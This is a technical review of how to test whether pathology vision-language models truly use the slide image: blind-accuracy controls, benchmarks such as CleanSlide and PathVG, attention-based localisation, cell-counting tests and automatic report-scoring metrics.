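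Some of the multimodal gains overstate how much the image helps, because accuracy without images was below chance. On the yes/no questions of Quilt-VQA, GPT-5.4 scored 42.5% without images, while random guessing would score 50%. So 7.5 points of its 25.7-point gain require no vision. Testers should report the chance level beside the gain.

The team built a new benchmark, PathBind, whose questions were meant to depend more on the image. They started with 13,139 public questions and removed those that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly without images. They then removed any that at least three of five other language models answered correctly. Two pathologists reviewed the rest and kept 1,500, and the team added 600 questions from a private teaching atlas. Images helped more on PathBind than on the public benchmarks, but without them Gemini 3 Pro still averaged 54.2% and GPT-5.4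 50.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

PathBind's questions on cell morphology are the most relevant to malignant features, since they cover nuclear atypia, mitoses and necrosis.

| PathBind questions on cell morphology | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, filtered public questions | 74.8% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4, filtered public questions | 75.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, private atlas | 82.5% | 53.3% |
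| GPT-5.4, private atlas | 83.3% | 64.2% |

Both models use the image, which raises their scores here by 19 to 29 points. Without it, they still choose the right description of the cells about half the time or more. GPT-5.4 drafted the atlas questions, which may help explain why it did so well on them without images.

The team uses the term "domain training illusion" for cases where tuning a model for pathology raises its accuracy without a proportional rise in the image's contribution. Their main example compares Patho-R1-7B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model it was built on, on PathMMU's small test set. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points with images and 17.3 points without them, so multimodal gain, the difference between the two accuracies, fell by 5.8 points. Patho-R1-7B's attention also overlapped less with the relevant tissue.

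The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the benchmark, as their results for four pairs of models show.

| Change in multimodal gain after tuning, in points | PathMMU, small test set | PathMMU, full test set | Average of public benchmarks | PathBind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patho-R1-7B | −5.8 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Quilt-LLaVA | +1.4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −1.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | −1.7 | −0.3 | −1.7 | +2.9 |
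| PathGen-LLaVA | +7.2 | +6.2 | +0.9 | +4.1 |

Patho-R1's 5.8-point drop disappears on the full PathMMU test set, so it doesn't show a general effect of pathology training. PathGen-LLaVA gained more from images after tuning in every column, though the swap test suggests that some of this gain came from having any image at all. All four tuned models became more accurate on average, and the "illusion" is the assumption that they did so by interpreting tissue better. Most of Patho-R1's improvement did not require an image.

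### Blank slides, whole slides and lesions

A model that detects metastases should do better with a whole slide than with a blank image, and better still when shown the lesion. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), from the group that tested SlideChat, checked this in 17 models in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* They used 129 lymph-node slides from CAMELYON16, a public collection for detecting the spread of breast cancer. Each model answered the same question about metastasis with a blank image, with the whole slide and with the region experts had marked as the lesion.

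Most models gave identical answers in all three conditions, often repeating a diagnosis even for the blank image. The problem affected patch models, slide models, models tuned for reasoning and agents that choose where to look. A model that misses a small metastasis in a whole slide may have looked in the wrong place, but that can't explain a failure in the lesion condition, where the image shows the lesion itself.

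Tumor-free nodes matter most for testing false reports of cancer. They contain no lesion, so the useful comparison is between the model's answers for a blank image and for the whole slide. If the model reports a metastasis in both, nothing in the tissue caused the false alarm. Specificity alone would count this error but not identify its source.

### CleanSlide and evidence-weighted accuracy

Lymph node slides support only one kind of question, so the same team built CleanSlide, a benchmark of 148,654 four-option questions on 9,985 TCGA slides from 32 cancer types. No patient or contributing hospital appears in both the training and the test data. The team also rewrote questions that revealed the answer and answer options that stood out because of their length. A text-only language model still answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 52% on SlideBench and 67% on WSI-Bench, another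 slide benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on three sets of test questions. Layer A has all 28,923 questions. Layer B keeps the 13,717 that a vote of three general-purpose VLMs gets wrong without the slide. Layer C keeps the 2,501 that seven models all get wrong without the slide. SlideChat's accuracy fell from 62.0% on layer A to 44.7% on layer B and 8.8% on layer C.

The 8.8% exaggerates SlideChat's weakness relative to other models because SlideChat was one of the seven used to select the questions in layer C. Layer C contains only questions that SlideChat got wrong without the slide, so it would have scored zero if it had repeated those answers. WSI-LLaVA scored 30.8% on layer C but was not used in the selection, so comparing the two scores is unfair to SlideChat.

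The team's main score is evidence-weighted accuracy (EWA), which it computes on layer B:

$$\text{EWA}=A_{\text{image}}\times\max\left(0,\ \frac{A_{\text{image}}-A_{\text{blind}}}{1-A_{\text{blind}}}\right).$$

$A_{\text{image}}$ is accuracy with the image and $A_{\text{blind}}$ is blind accuracy. The fraction measures how much of the possible improvement over blind accuracy the model achieved. Multiplying by $A_{\text{image}}$ lowers the score of models that are inaccurate even with the image.

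SlideChat scored 0.4472 with the image and 0.4101 without it. The image raised the score by 0.0371, which is 6.3% of the 0.5899 needed to reach a perfect score of 1. Multiplying that 6.3% by the score with the image, 0.4472, gives 0.0281, an EWA of 2.81%.

EWA is not a gain in percentage points. It exceeds a positive multimodal gain whenever accuracy with the image and blind accuracy add up to more than 100%. SlideChat's multimodal gain was 3.7 points, more than its EWA. PairSlide, which the team trained on pairs of slides with opposite findings, had a gain of 9.6 points and an EWA of 15.29%. The abstract says the method "gains 15.29% from image evidence", which a reader could easily mistake for points of accuracy.

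| Model, layer B | Without image | With image | Gain in points | EWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patho-R1 | 39.75% | 41.67% | 1.9 | 1.33% |
| WSI-LLaVA | 43.44% | 46.62% | 3.2 | 2.62% |
| SlideChat | 41.01% | 44.72% | 3.7 | 2.81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.06% | 22.06% | 19.0 | 4.32% |
| PairSlide | 57.76% | 67.35% | 9.6 | 15.29% |

Qwen3-VL-8B's result shows why the team didn't use the plain gain. The model has the largest gain in the table, but its accuracy with the image is below the 25% expected from guessing. Its blind score is tiny largely because it was one of the three models that selected layer B. EWA reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, and Qwen3-VL-8B still scores above the 2.81% that the abstract gives for the best published model.

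EWA also doesn't show when the slide makes a model less accurate, because it gives that model zero, the same score as a model the slide doesn't affect. On 7,274 questions about BCNB, a separate collection of breast biopsies, SmartPath-R1's accuracy was 51.2% without the slide and 48.2% with it, so its EWA was zero. Testers should therefore report both accuracies as well as any combined score.

SlideChat made more use of the slide on BCNB, where it scored 50.9% with the slide and 44.8% without it. EAGLE, a patch-based model, gained almost 13 points from seeing the slide. How much a model depends on the slide therefore varies with the questions, and a model that fails to use images on one benchmark may still use them on another.

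Flaws in the questions limit how precise any of these scores can be. Pathologists' review of a sample suggests that about 82% of the questions CleanSlide took from older benchmarks need the slide, and about 86% have a medically correct answer key. Even a perfect reader of slides would lose points on questions with an incorrect key.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two real slides with the same question, one showing the finding and one not. In CleanSlide, the two slides come from different patients with the same type of cancer, and the same hospital contributed both, so neither the question nor the hospital's usual staining style indicates which slide has the finding.

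Zhang and colleagues use two measures on these pairs. Paired sensitivity is the average amount by which the model's answer probabilities differ between the slides:

$$\text{Sens}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y\left|p(y\mid x_A,q)-p(y\mid x_B,q)\right|\right],$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the slides with and without the finding, $q$ is the question and $y$ runs over the answer options. If a model gives "present" a probability of 0.70 on one slide and 0.60 on the other, and "absent" gets the rest, the pair's sensitivity is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The maximum is 2. This is unrelated to a model's sensitivity to cancer.

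A model can also change its probabilities because of staining or noise. Directional accuracy therefore measures whether its answers change in the right direction. It uses only pairs where the model gives two different answers and one of them is correct for $x_A$. The score is the share of these pairs in which the model gives that correct answer for $x_A$ rather than for $x_B$, and chance is 50%.

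Suppose a model answers 100 pairs and gives both slides the same answer in 80. In 18 of the other 20, it answers "present" for just one slide, and in 12 of those 18 it picks the right one. Its directional accuracy is 12/18, or 67%, although it separated the slides correctly in only 12 of 100 pairs. PairSlide's real results were a directional accuracy of 65.5% and a paired sensitivity of 0.108, which means that swapping the slide moved only about 5 percentage points of probability between answers.

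Directional accuracy misses the most important error when testing for false signs of cancer. If a model answers "necrosis is present" for both slides, the calculation excludes the pair, even though the model has reported necrosis in tissue that has none. Testers should also report the share of slides without the finding on which the model still reports it.

Even a perfect reader wouldn't change its answer on every pair, because the labels come from reports on the whole specimen and the model is given only one slide. That slide may not contain the necrosis described in the report. To test for false findings, a pathologist should confirm that the finding is absent from the slide itself.

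### Clinical priors as legitimate knowledge

Pathologists use priors too. They expect different diseases in a child's bone than in an elderly patient's colon, and would be worse at their job if they didn't. By this reasoning, a model that answers correctly from the text has shown medical knowledge, and a high score without the slide is not a flaw.

Zhang and colleagues largely agree. They describe diagnosis as Bayesian and don't treat the clinical prior as contamination, so CleanSlide keeps questions that a language model can answer from text alone, and they report blind accuracy to show what the slide adds. In a counterfactual pair, the prior is the same for both slides, so it can't help the model tell them apart.

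A diagnosis such as "This is probably a carcinoma" can properly rest on age, organ and base rates, but a description should rest on what the slide shows. "Mitoses are frequent" reports an observation, so a model that infers it from the likely diagnosis misstates its evidence even when the statement is true. A pathologist who already suspects cancer may then take the reported mitoses as independent support, although the model inferred them from the same expectation.

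A blind score also reflects factors other than clinical knowledge, such as a model's preference for certain answer positions. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, even though the name adds no medical information. Even a true clinical prior can mislead when the patients change, for example from a tumor archive to routine biopsies, most of which are benign.

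### From multiple choice to free text

Nearly all these results come from multiple-choice questions, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results may differ for free text. The answer options give the model features to choose from, so the tests don't show which features it would report unprompted. On CleanSlide, the models didn't write answers, and the team instead took the option letter with the highest score. Blind accuracy therefore can't be used to calculate how often models invent features.

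The closest free-text evidence comes from breast cancer reports. *CLASP* (Khan, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) compared the findings in generated reports with those in pathologists' reports. Its basic report generator had an F1 score of 0.432, while listing the four most common findings for every slide would have scored 0.403. A classifier in the same system, which wrote no text, scored 0.499, so the slides contained information that the report generator did not use.

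This fits a model that writes what reports usually contain. But all the cases were cancers and the output was compared with written reports, so the experiment doesn't show how often the generator would invent malignant features in benign tissue.

The image controls are easy to apply to free text. Suppose a model mentions a malignant feature in 30 of 100 descriptions of benign slides. The tester then runs the same prompt 100 times without the image. If about 30 of these descriptions also mention a malignant feature, the prior alone could explain the false findings. If only 3 do, and the model hasn't declined most of the requests, something in the benign tissue probably triggers the false findings, which would suggest that the model is misreading the image.

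The tester can also swap in a malignant slide of the same organ and count malignant features again, a check that refusals can't distort. If the share of descriptions that mention them rises from 30% to 90%, the model is using the image despite its false alarms. If it rises only to 35%, the slide has little influence on what the model writes. Both tests need several descriptions per slide because the output varies between runs.

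## Testing whether the model can locate and count the cells it describes

A model whose answers change with the slide is using the image, but it may be relying on color or gland outlines rather than the cells it mentions. Asking it to locate or count those cells tests this more directly. A model can produce "mitoses are frequent" from its language prior alone, but it needs the image to give the coordinates of a dividing nucleus. ANTONI-α reported 10 to 15 mitoses per high-power field in tissue where mitoses were rare, and it would have had to mark that many nuclei to support its count.

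### Overlap, precision and recall

In the basic test, a pathologist draws a box around a feature, the model draws its own, and the tester compares the two areas. If $M$ is the model's region and $R$ is the pathologist's, the three usual measures are

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap R|}{|M\cup R|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|M\cap R|}{|M|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|M\cap R|}{|R|}.$$

"Overlap" usually means intersection over union (IoU). Precision is the share of the model's region that lies inside the pathologist's, and recall is the share of the pathologist's region that the model covered.

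Suppose the image is 1,000 pixels on each side, the pathologist's box covers 40,000 pixels, the model's box covers 60,000, and the two boxes overlap by 30,000. The union is 70,000 pixels, so IoU is 43%, precision is 50% and recall is 75%. If the model drew its box around the whole image, recall would be 100%, but precision and IoU would both be 4%.

Boxes work better for glands and clusters than for single cells. At 40×, where a pixel covers about 0.25 micrometers, a nucleus 10 micrometers wide spans 40 pixels. A box of the right size that sits 10 pixels too far right and 10 too low has an IoU of 39%, which fails the common threshold of 50%, although anyone could see which nucleus the box marks. For mitoses, it is better to ask the model for a point and count a hit if the point falls on the nucleus.

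A model that handles coordinates badly can choose a square from a grid drawn over the image instead of giving coordinates. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) used this method with chest X-rays and counted a square as correct if the expert's outline of the disease covered at least half of the square. A mitosis is too small to fill half a square, so for single cells the correct square is the one that contains the nucleus.

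Whatever the format, the model needs a way to answer "none". *A Versatile Pathology Co-pilot via Reasoning Enhanced Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) uses a detection prompt that names a category to detect and specifies how to write the boxes, but gives no instruction for images where the category is absent. Like the question "Where is the necrosis?", such a prompt presupposes that the finding is present, even when the tissue is benign. Testers should tell the model that an empty list is acceptable and report the share of benign images on which it still draws a box.

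### Models that draw boxes

The largest test of this kind in pathology is *PathVG* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2025), in which a model reads a phrase and must output one box around the region it describes. The dataset has 27,610 images at 20× and 40× magnification, with 33,500 boxes. Pathologists drew the first boxes, a detector trained on them proposed more, and GPT-4V wrote phrases for the boxed regions. Zhong, Hao and colleagues tested eight methods, all trained on this dataset.

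| Method | 40×: boxes correct (IoU threshold 0.7) | 40×: mean IoU | 20×: boxes correct (IoU threshold 0.5) | 20×: mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKNet, Zhong and colleagues' own | 80.5% | 76.9% | 61.7% | 53.0% |
| LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM | 73.5% | 70.2% | 53.5% | 48.3% |
| SeqTR, a general grounding model | 72.7% | 71.1% | 42.6% | 36.8% |

Models can evidently learn to place boxes on tissue, although they do worse at 20× even with the easier threshold. But these scores probably overstate how well the models recognize the features. Some phrases include the position, such as "Bottom right corner, tumor-infiltrating area, rounded cluster of cancer cells", so a model can find the right quarter of the image from the words alone. Testers can measure this effect by running the same phrases with a blank image, or remove it by deleting the position from the phrases.

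The reference boxes are also doubtful. In a reply to the conference's reviewers, Zhong and colleagues wrote that their pathologists judged 41% of the data they reviewed to be incorrect and discarded it. Two other pathologists later examined 2,467 of the remaining test phrases for PathBind, and the review excluded 970 (39%) because of inaccurate boxes. A model can therefore lose points for not matching an inaccurate box, or gain them by learning to imitate the detector that proposed many of the boxes.

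PathVG doesn't measure false findings at all, since every phrase describes something in the image and the model always has to draw a box. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) comes closer. It had models box regions of immune infiltrate, where immune cells have moved into the tissue, and included images with no infiltrate, on which any box counted as a false positive. The score is F1, which for boxes is

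$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of boxes that match a real region, $FP$ the number that match none, and $FN$ the number of real regions the model missed.

| Model | F1, match at IoU ≥ 0.1 | F1, match at IoU ≥ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 46.9% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.9% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.7% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 15.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 8.9% | 3.8% |
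| PathGen-LLaVA-13B (pathology-tuned) | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Patho-R1-7B (pathology-tuned) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Even at a very lenient IoU threshold of 0.1, the best general-purpose models scored below 50%, which means they made more than two errors (false boxes or missed regions) for each correct box. A 4-billion-parameter model that the team trained for the task improved from 12.0% to 60.3%, so the images contain enough information to score higher than the general-purpose models did.

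The pathology-tuned models probably scored zero more because they couldn't write boxes in the required format than because they couldn't detect immune cells. The F1 score also combines false boxes on images without infiltrate with misplaced boxes on images that have some. Testers should report the first kind separately, because it is the most useful number for finding invented features.

### Turning attention into a region

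For models that can't draw boxes, researchers often use attention instead. As a language model processes each token, it assigns weights to the earlier tokens and to the image patches, and these weights determine how much each contributes to its calculation. Anyone with access to the model's internals can see which patches got the most weight.

PathBind-Grounding, the part of PathBind that tests location, consists of 500 PathVG regions that passed expert review. Zhang and colleagues tested ten open models on it, as follows:

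1. They gave the model an image and the instruction "Look at the image and locate:", followed by the phrase.
2. For each token of the phrase, they averaged its attention to every patch over the middle third of the model's layers.
3. They kept the highest value that any token of the phrase gave each patch.
4. They smoothed the resulting map and enlarged it to the size of the image.
5. They kept the 20% of pixels with the highest values and compared this region with the pathologists' box.

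The 380 regions in test A come from PathVG's 40× images and the 120 in test B from its 20× images.

| Model | IoU, test A | IoU, test B | Precision, test A | Precision, test B | Recall, test A | Recall, test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.3% | 8.2% | 29.4% | 8.4% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.6% | 9.9% | 27.2% | 10.1% | 68.6% | 80.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 17.6% | 3.0% | 23.7% | 3.1% | 51.6% | 26.7% |
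| Patho-R1-7B | 17.4% | 7.2% | 23.1% | 7.5% | 55.9% | 63.3% |
| Quilt-LLaVA | 12.4% | 4.0% | 18.3% | 4.2% | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 10.0% | 3.9% | 13.3% | 4.0% | 32.4% | 40.5% |

The highest IoU of any model was 23.3% on test A and 9.9% on test B. Qwen3-VL-8B had a recall of 80.3% on test B, but its precision was 10.1%, so about nine tenths of the region it attended to lay outside the box. That region covered a fifth of the image, which is too large to count as localizing the feature.

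The scoring method causes some of this imprecision, however. The attended region always covers 20% of the image, while the median box covers only 4.8%, so even if the region contained a whole box of that size, precision and IoU could not exceed 24% (4.8/20). The ratio of precision to recall suggests that the boxes in test B cover only about 2.5% of the image, which limits both scores to about 13%, not far above Qwen3-VL-8B's 10.1%.

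Shrinking the region to the size of the boxes gives a better test. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with regions covering 5% to 40% of the image. At 5%, a perfect map could match a median-sized box almost exactly, but Qwen2.5-VL's IoU over both test sets rose only from 19.7% to 21.1%. If the region and the box were always the same size, an IoU of 21.1% would mean that they shared about 35% of their area. Random placement would give about 5%, so the attention carries some information about location, but most of the region still lies outside the box. Smoothing blurs the map and probably reduces the overlap somewhat for the smallest regions.

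### Spread of attention and the named feature

Zhang and colleagues also measured how widely the attention spreads. If patch $i$ receives a share $p_i$ of it, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

and the effective support is $\exp(H)$, the number of patches that would give the same entropy if they all received equal attention. With all the attention on one patch, $\exp(H)$ is 1. With equal attention on all $N$ patches, it is $N$. For four patches with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $H$ is 0.94 and $\exp(H)$ is about 2.6.

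In every model, the effective support exceeded 90% of the patches, so attention was spread almost evenly. This is weaker evidence of poor localization than it looks. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches, the feature covers 50 of them, and each of those 50 gets four times as much attention as any other patch. The effective support is about 904 patches, or 90%, even though the 50 highest attention values mark the feature perfectly. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating high effective support as proof that a model lacks grounding, and use the measure only to compare models.

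The results for different phrases are more worrying. For each image, the team made one attention map for the correct phrase and two for phrases that belonged to other images, then calculated how strongly the three maps correlated. The correlation was high for most models, so their attention barely moved when the named feature changed. A map from one of these models can't support a claim about mitoses in particular, because a phrase naming something else would produce nearly the same map.

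The borrowed phrases make this test somewhat harsh. Many PathVG phrases describe clusters of tumor cells, so two of them may fit the same place, and a phrase that describes something absent has no correct location. A more rigorous version would use pairs of features that are both present but far apart, such as a mitosis in one corner and necrosis in another.

Tuning for pathology had mixed effects on these maps.

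| Pathology or medical model, compared with its general model | Change in IoU, points | Change in recall, points |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| PathGen-LLaVA | +1.2 | +5.1 |
| Quilt-LLaVA | −3.7 | −10.7 |
| Patho-R1-7B | −4.7 | −15.4 |

These comparisons are fairer than the ranking of all ten models, because some of the general models, including the Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL models, learned to output boxes in their original training and LLaVA-1.5 did not. Location improved in two pairs and got worse in the other two, so tuning had no consistent effect on it. All four tuned models had become more accurate in their answers, so a gain in accuracy does not show that location has improved too.

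### Attention as evidence, and what masking adds

Attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a model used. A patch can receive a large weight and hardly change the answer. The vision encoder also mixes information between patches before the language model receives them, so the vector for one patch may describe tissue some distance away. The IoU also depends on which layers the attention is taken from. For InternVL3-8B, it was higher for the last third of the layers than for the middle third. The makers of closed models such as GPT and Gemini don't release attention weights, so outsiders can't run the test on those models.

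An attention map can't prove that a description is unfounded or that the model read the cells correctly. Boxes and points that the model outputs avoid part of this problem because a pathologist can mark them right or wrong, and they also work for closed models. But a model can write "mitoses are present" for an unrelated reason and then mark a dark nucleus when asked for a location.

Masking tests whether the region containing a feature affects the model's answer. The tester covers the feature, asks for the description again and checks whether the model still reports it. Normal tissue from the same slide makes a better cover than a black square. As a control, the tester covers an equally large area elsewhere. Suppose a model reports mitoses on 80 slides that have them. If it still reports them on 76 slides with the control area covered and on 72 with every mitosis covered, only about four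 of the 80 reports depended on the mitoses.

On benign tissue, the same procedure helps distinguish misreading from hallucination. The tester asks the model to point to the mitosis it reported, then covers that spot. If the model stops reporting a mitosis, it probably mistook something there, such as a dying cell, for one. If it keeps reporting a mitosis and points to a new spot each time the last one is covered, the claim more likely comes from the language prior.

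### PathoVernier's counting questions

A count is easier to check than a location because it requires only a reference number, not coordinates. *See, Measure, and Reason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PathoVernier, a benchmark of 759 questions about cell composition. Its images come from five public collections in which the position and type of each nucleus are already marked, so a program can count the nuclei in any region. Four pathologists reviewed 786 candidate questions, and the team dropped 27.

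The questions divide almost evenly into four tasks:

| Task | What the model must decide | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Region selection | Which region has the most of one cell type | Highest count among regions of equal area |
| Region comparison | How one cell type compares between two regions | "Much fewer" at half or less, "much more" at double or more, otherwise "comparable" |
| Cell-type comparison | How two cell types compare across the image | The same |
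| Two-step composition | Which region has the most of one type, and what share of that region's nuclei it makes up | Highest count, then low, middle or high by thresholds in the question |

Models also had to report the counts behind their answer. A count passed if it was within one nucleus or 10% of the reference, whichever was larger, so the passing range was 6 to 8 for a reference count of 7 and 52 to 62 for a reference count of 57. The last column of the next table shows the "right answer, wrong reason" rate, which is the share of counts that failed among correct answers with complete counts.

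| Model | Correct answers | Counts within tolerance, all questions | Right answer, wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 29.6% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.4% | 21.0% | 75.6% |
| InternVL3-38B | 45% | 15.3% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44% | 17.8% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.4% | 6.8% | 85.4% |

Even when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly, about two thirds of its counts were wrong. The images were 51 to 128 micrometers wide and the team enlarged them to 512 pixels, so a 10-micrometer nucleus spanned at least 40 pixels. Resolution therefore doesn't explain the wrong counts. Newer versions have since replaced both closed models.

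In one two-step question, the selected region had 7 lymphocytes among 29 nuclei, or 24%. Gemini reported 12 among 47, or 26%. Both counts were far too high, but Gemini still reached the correct answer, "low", because overcounting both by a similar factor barely changes the proportion. The same error would matter for mitoses, because a tumor's grade depends on their number in a given area.

Some errors were much larger. When asked to compare the connective-tissue and inflammatory nuclei in one image, Gemini reported 2 connective-tissue nuclei and 65 inflammatory nuclei, but the image contained 57 and 44. In another image, Gemini reported 12 tumor nuclei in the top half and 8 in the bottom half, but there were 15 and 2. Six of the eight it reported in the bottom half did not exist or belonged to another kind of cell.

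A model can get the total nearly right and still put cells in the wrong places. ASPECT, which was trained to report cell counts, gave 47 tumor nuclei for an image with 46, but placed 36 of them in a band of the image that contained only 10.

The pathology-tuned models did worst, with Patho-R1 at 22% and both Quilt-LLaVA and PathGen-LLaVA at 12%. Guessing would score about 25% if region questions have four options, comparisons three and two-step questions twelve, so these models must often have failed to give a usable answer. PathGen-LLaVA and Patho-R1 did not report a complete set of counts for any of the 759 questions. These scores show that the models can't follow the instructions, but don't measure how well they can tell the cells apart.

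PathoVernier tests little that bears on false signs of cancer. It has no questions about mitoses, and where the source collections label dying cells, the most common look-alikes for mitoses, it leaves them out of its counts. More than half its questions (400 of 759) use a collection of colon images that doesn't separate tumor cells from normal epithelium, so a model could mistake every healthy gland in those images for a tumor without losing points.

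### Counting mitoses in a description

For mitoses, the tester should ask the model for a list of coordinates and have a program count the entries, because the model's own total can be wrong even when its list is right. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), GPT-6.1 listed and counted shapes in 50 crowded artificial scenes. Its list was exact in 20 scenes, but the totals it stated were wrong in 19 of those 20.

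Coordinates also show what kind of error the model made. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) had models tag the objects they counted in non-medical images. It distinguishes duplicates (one object tagged twice), phantoms (a tag with no object), omissions, and stated totals that don't match the number of tags. In a tissue image, a phantom would be a tagged mitosis that isn't there. Letting a model see the tags it had placed didn't reliably help. On images of dots, the share of exact counts fell by 22 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and did not change for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

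Suppose pathologists mark 4 mitoses in an image, and a model lists 12, of which 3 fall on the marked nuclei. Its precision is 25%, its recall is 75%, and its F1 is 2 × 3/(12 + 4), or 0.375. Marzahl and Napora (2025), in *A bag of tricks for real-time Mitotic Figure detection*, report an F1 of 0.81 for a program that only detects mitoses. They trained it specifically on necrotic tissue and debris to reduce false alarms. The program still makes too many errors to replace pathologists as the reference.

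On tissue without mitoses, recall is undefined and a single false mark makes precision zero, so the useful measure is the number of false marks per square millimeter. One false mark in a square patch 0.1 mm wide is a rate of 100 per mm², so the test needs large areas of benign tissue.

The tests above all tell the model which feature to look for. To test a free description, the tester can ask the model to describe the image and give coordinates for each malignant feature it mentions. Asking for coordinates may lead the model to mention fewer features, or to add some that are easy to locate. The tester can measure this effect by running the same slides with and without the request.

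## Scoring descriptions automatically

Pathologists can check only a small share of the descriptions that models produce. In the REG 2025 competition, 20 teams submitted reports on 1,000 slides in the first phase and 22 teams did so in the second, a total of 42,000 reports. A pathologist would need 700 hours to spend one minute on each. Developers have the same problem whenever they compare versions of a model, so they rely on scores a program can calculate.

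| Score | What the program compares | Needs a reference report? |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Runs of one to four words | Yes |
| BERTScore | Vectors that represent each word in its context | Yes |
| RadGraph | Findings, body parts and the relations between them | Yes |
| Language model as judge | Whatever its instructions specify | Usually |
| Image-text alignment | Vectors that represent image patches and phrases | No |

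Evidence-weighted accuracy is also automatic, but it needs multiple-choice questions, so it can't score a free description.

### Word overlap and a missing "no"

BLEU comes from machine translation. It counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words in the generated text also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)\times(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs that match, $c$ is the length of the generated text and $r$ is the length of the reference. The first factor penalizes texts shorter than the reference.

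Suppose the pathologist wrote "The glands are regular, the nuclei are small and there are no mitoses", and the model wrote "The glands are regular, the nuclei are small and there are mitoses". All 12 of the model's words match, as do 10 of its 11 word pairs, 9 of its 10 three-word sequences and 8 of its 9 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these shares is 0.92. The length penalty is also 0.92, so the BLEU score is their product, 0.85. In a 100-word report, omitting one "no" from the middle would leave BLEU at about 0.97.

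A correct description that uses different words from the reference scores much lower. "Glands have a normal outline, nuclei are not enlarged, and no dividing cells are seen" shares no run of three or four words with the reference, so its BLEU is 0.

METEOR, a related score, gives some credit for synonyms but has the same weakness. In one example from Singh, Knudsen and colleagues, a model reported a low-grade precancerous change of the cervix instead of a high-grade one and scored 0.43. In another, the model correctly described a benign lymph node in different words from the pathologist's and scored 0.01.

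### Vectors, entities and report fields

BERTScore uses a language model to turn words into vectors, pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. It handles synonyms much better than BLEU. But if a description omits a "no", nearly every word still has a close match, so the average hardly changes.

RadGraph extracts findings from both texts, labels each as present, absent or uncertain, and compares the results. It can therefore distinguish "mitoses" from "no mitoses". But its developers built it for chest X-ray reports, so it may miss terms that occur only in pathology.

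The Clinical Report Quality Score (CRQS), which Singh, Knudsen and colleagues proposed, applies a similar idea to pathology. A program sorts each report into fields such as diagnosis, grade and necrosis, and then calculates

$$\text{CRQS}=\frac{0.3\,C+0.4\,K-0.2\,H-0.4\,D}{0.7}.$$

$C$ is the share of the reference's fields that the generated report gets right, and $K$ is the same share for the most important fields. $H$ is the share of generated fields that the reference doesn't support, and $D$ is the share of fields present in both reports whose values disagree. This formula comes from the paper's appendix. The version in the main text adds $0.2(1-H)$ and $0.4(1-D)$ instead of subtracting $0.2H$ and $0.4D$. That version can't go below zero, but the paper reports a score of −0.07 for the cervical case.

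An invented finding lowers the score only slightly. If a report gets all nine reference fields right but adds necrosis that the pathologist never mentioned, $H$ is 0.1 and the CRQS is 0.97. If the pathologist had written "no necrosis", the same invention would lower the CRQS to 0.87, assuming necrosis isn't one of the most important fields. The penalty depends heavily on whether the pathologist recorded that the feature was absent. The field list for TCGA reports has no entry for mitoses, so an invented mitosis may not affect the score for those reports at all.

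### Language models as judges

A language model can compare a description with a reference and list the false claims. It handles synonyms and negation far better than word counting does, but if the reference is a report, it can't check claims the report doesn't cover. Checking against the slide image instead requires a VLM, which may hallucinate too.

The judge's instructions greatly affect which errors it catches. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) has its judge split each text into single facts and keep the negations, which is the right approach for malignant features. A more lenient prompt, such as the one mentioned earlier that accepts "mitotic figures" as a match for "high mitotic rate", would miss the errors that matter here.

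Evidence on how well automatic judges agree with experts is mixed. For *ClinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for medical VLMs, two people with medical backgrounds labeled a tenth of the cases. On visual hallucinations, the judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (mean kappa 0.831 versus 0.861). *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that judges detect hallucinations poorly in summaries of clinical documents, and that some agree with experts less well than BERTScore does. Judges can also report flaws that a text does not contain, and may have the same weaknesses as other models from their family.

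A judge can be poor even when its raw agreement with human reviewers is high. For *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), two physicians reviewed 234 answers from Gemma-3, a Google model, that a judge had already assessed for signs of manipulation. Each physician agreed with the judge on about 82% of answers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.36 for one and 0.26 for the other. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced 71% to 76% agreement. The paper attributes the low kappas to the small number of positive cases, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians had a kappa of 0.78 with each other on the same answers.

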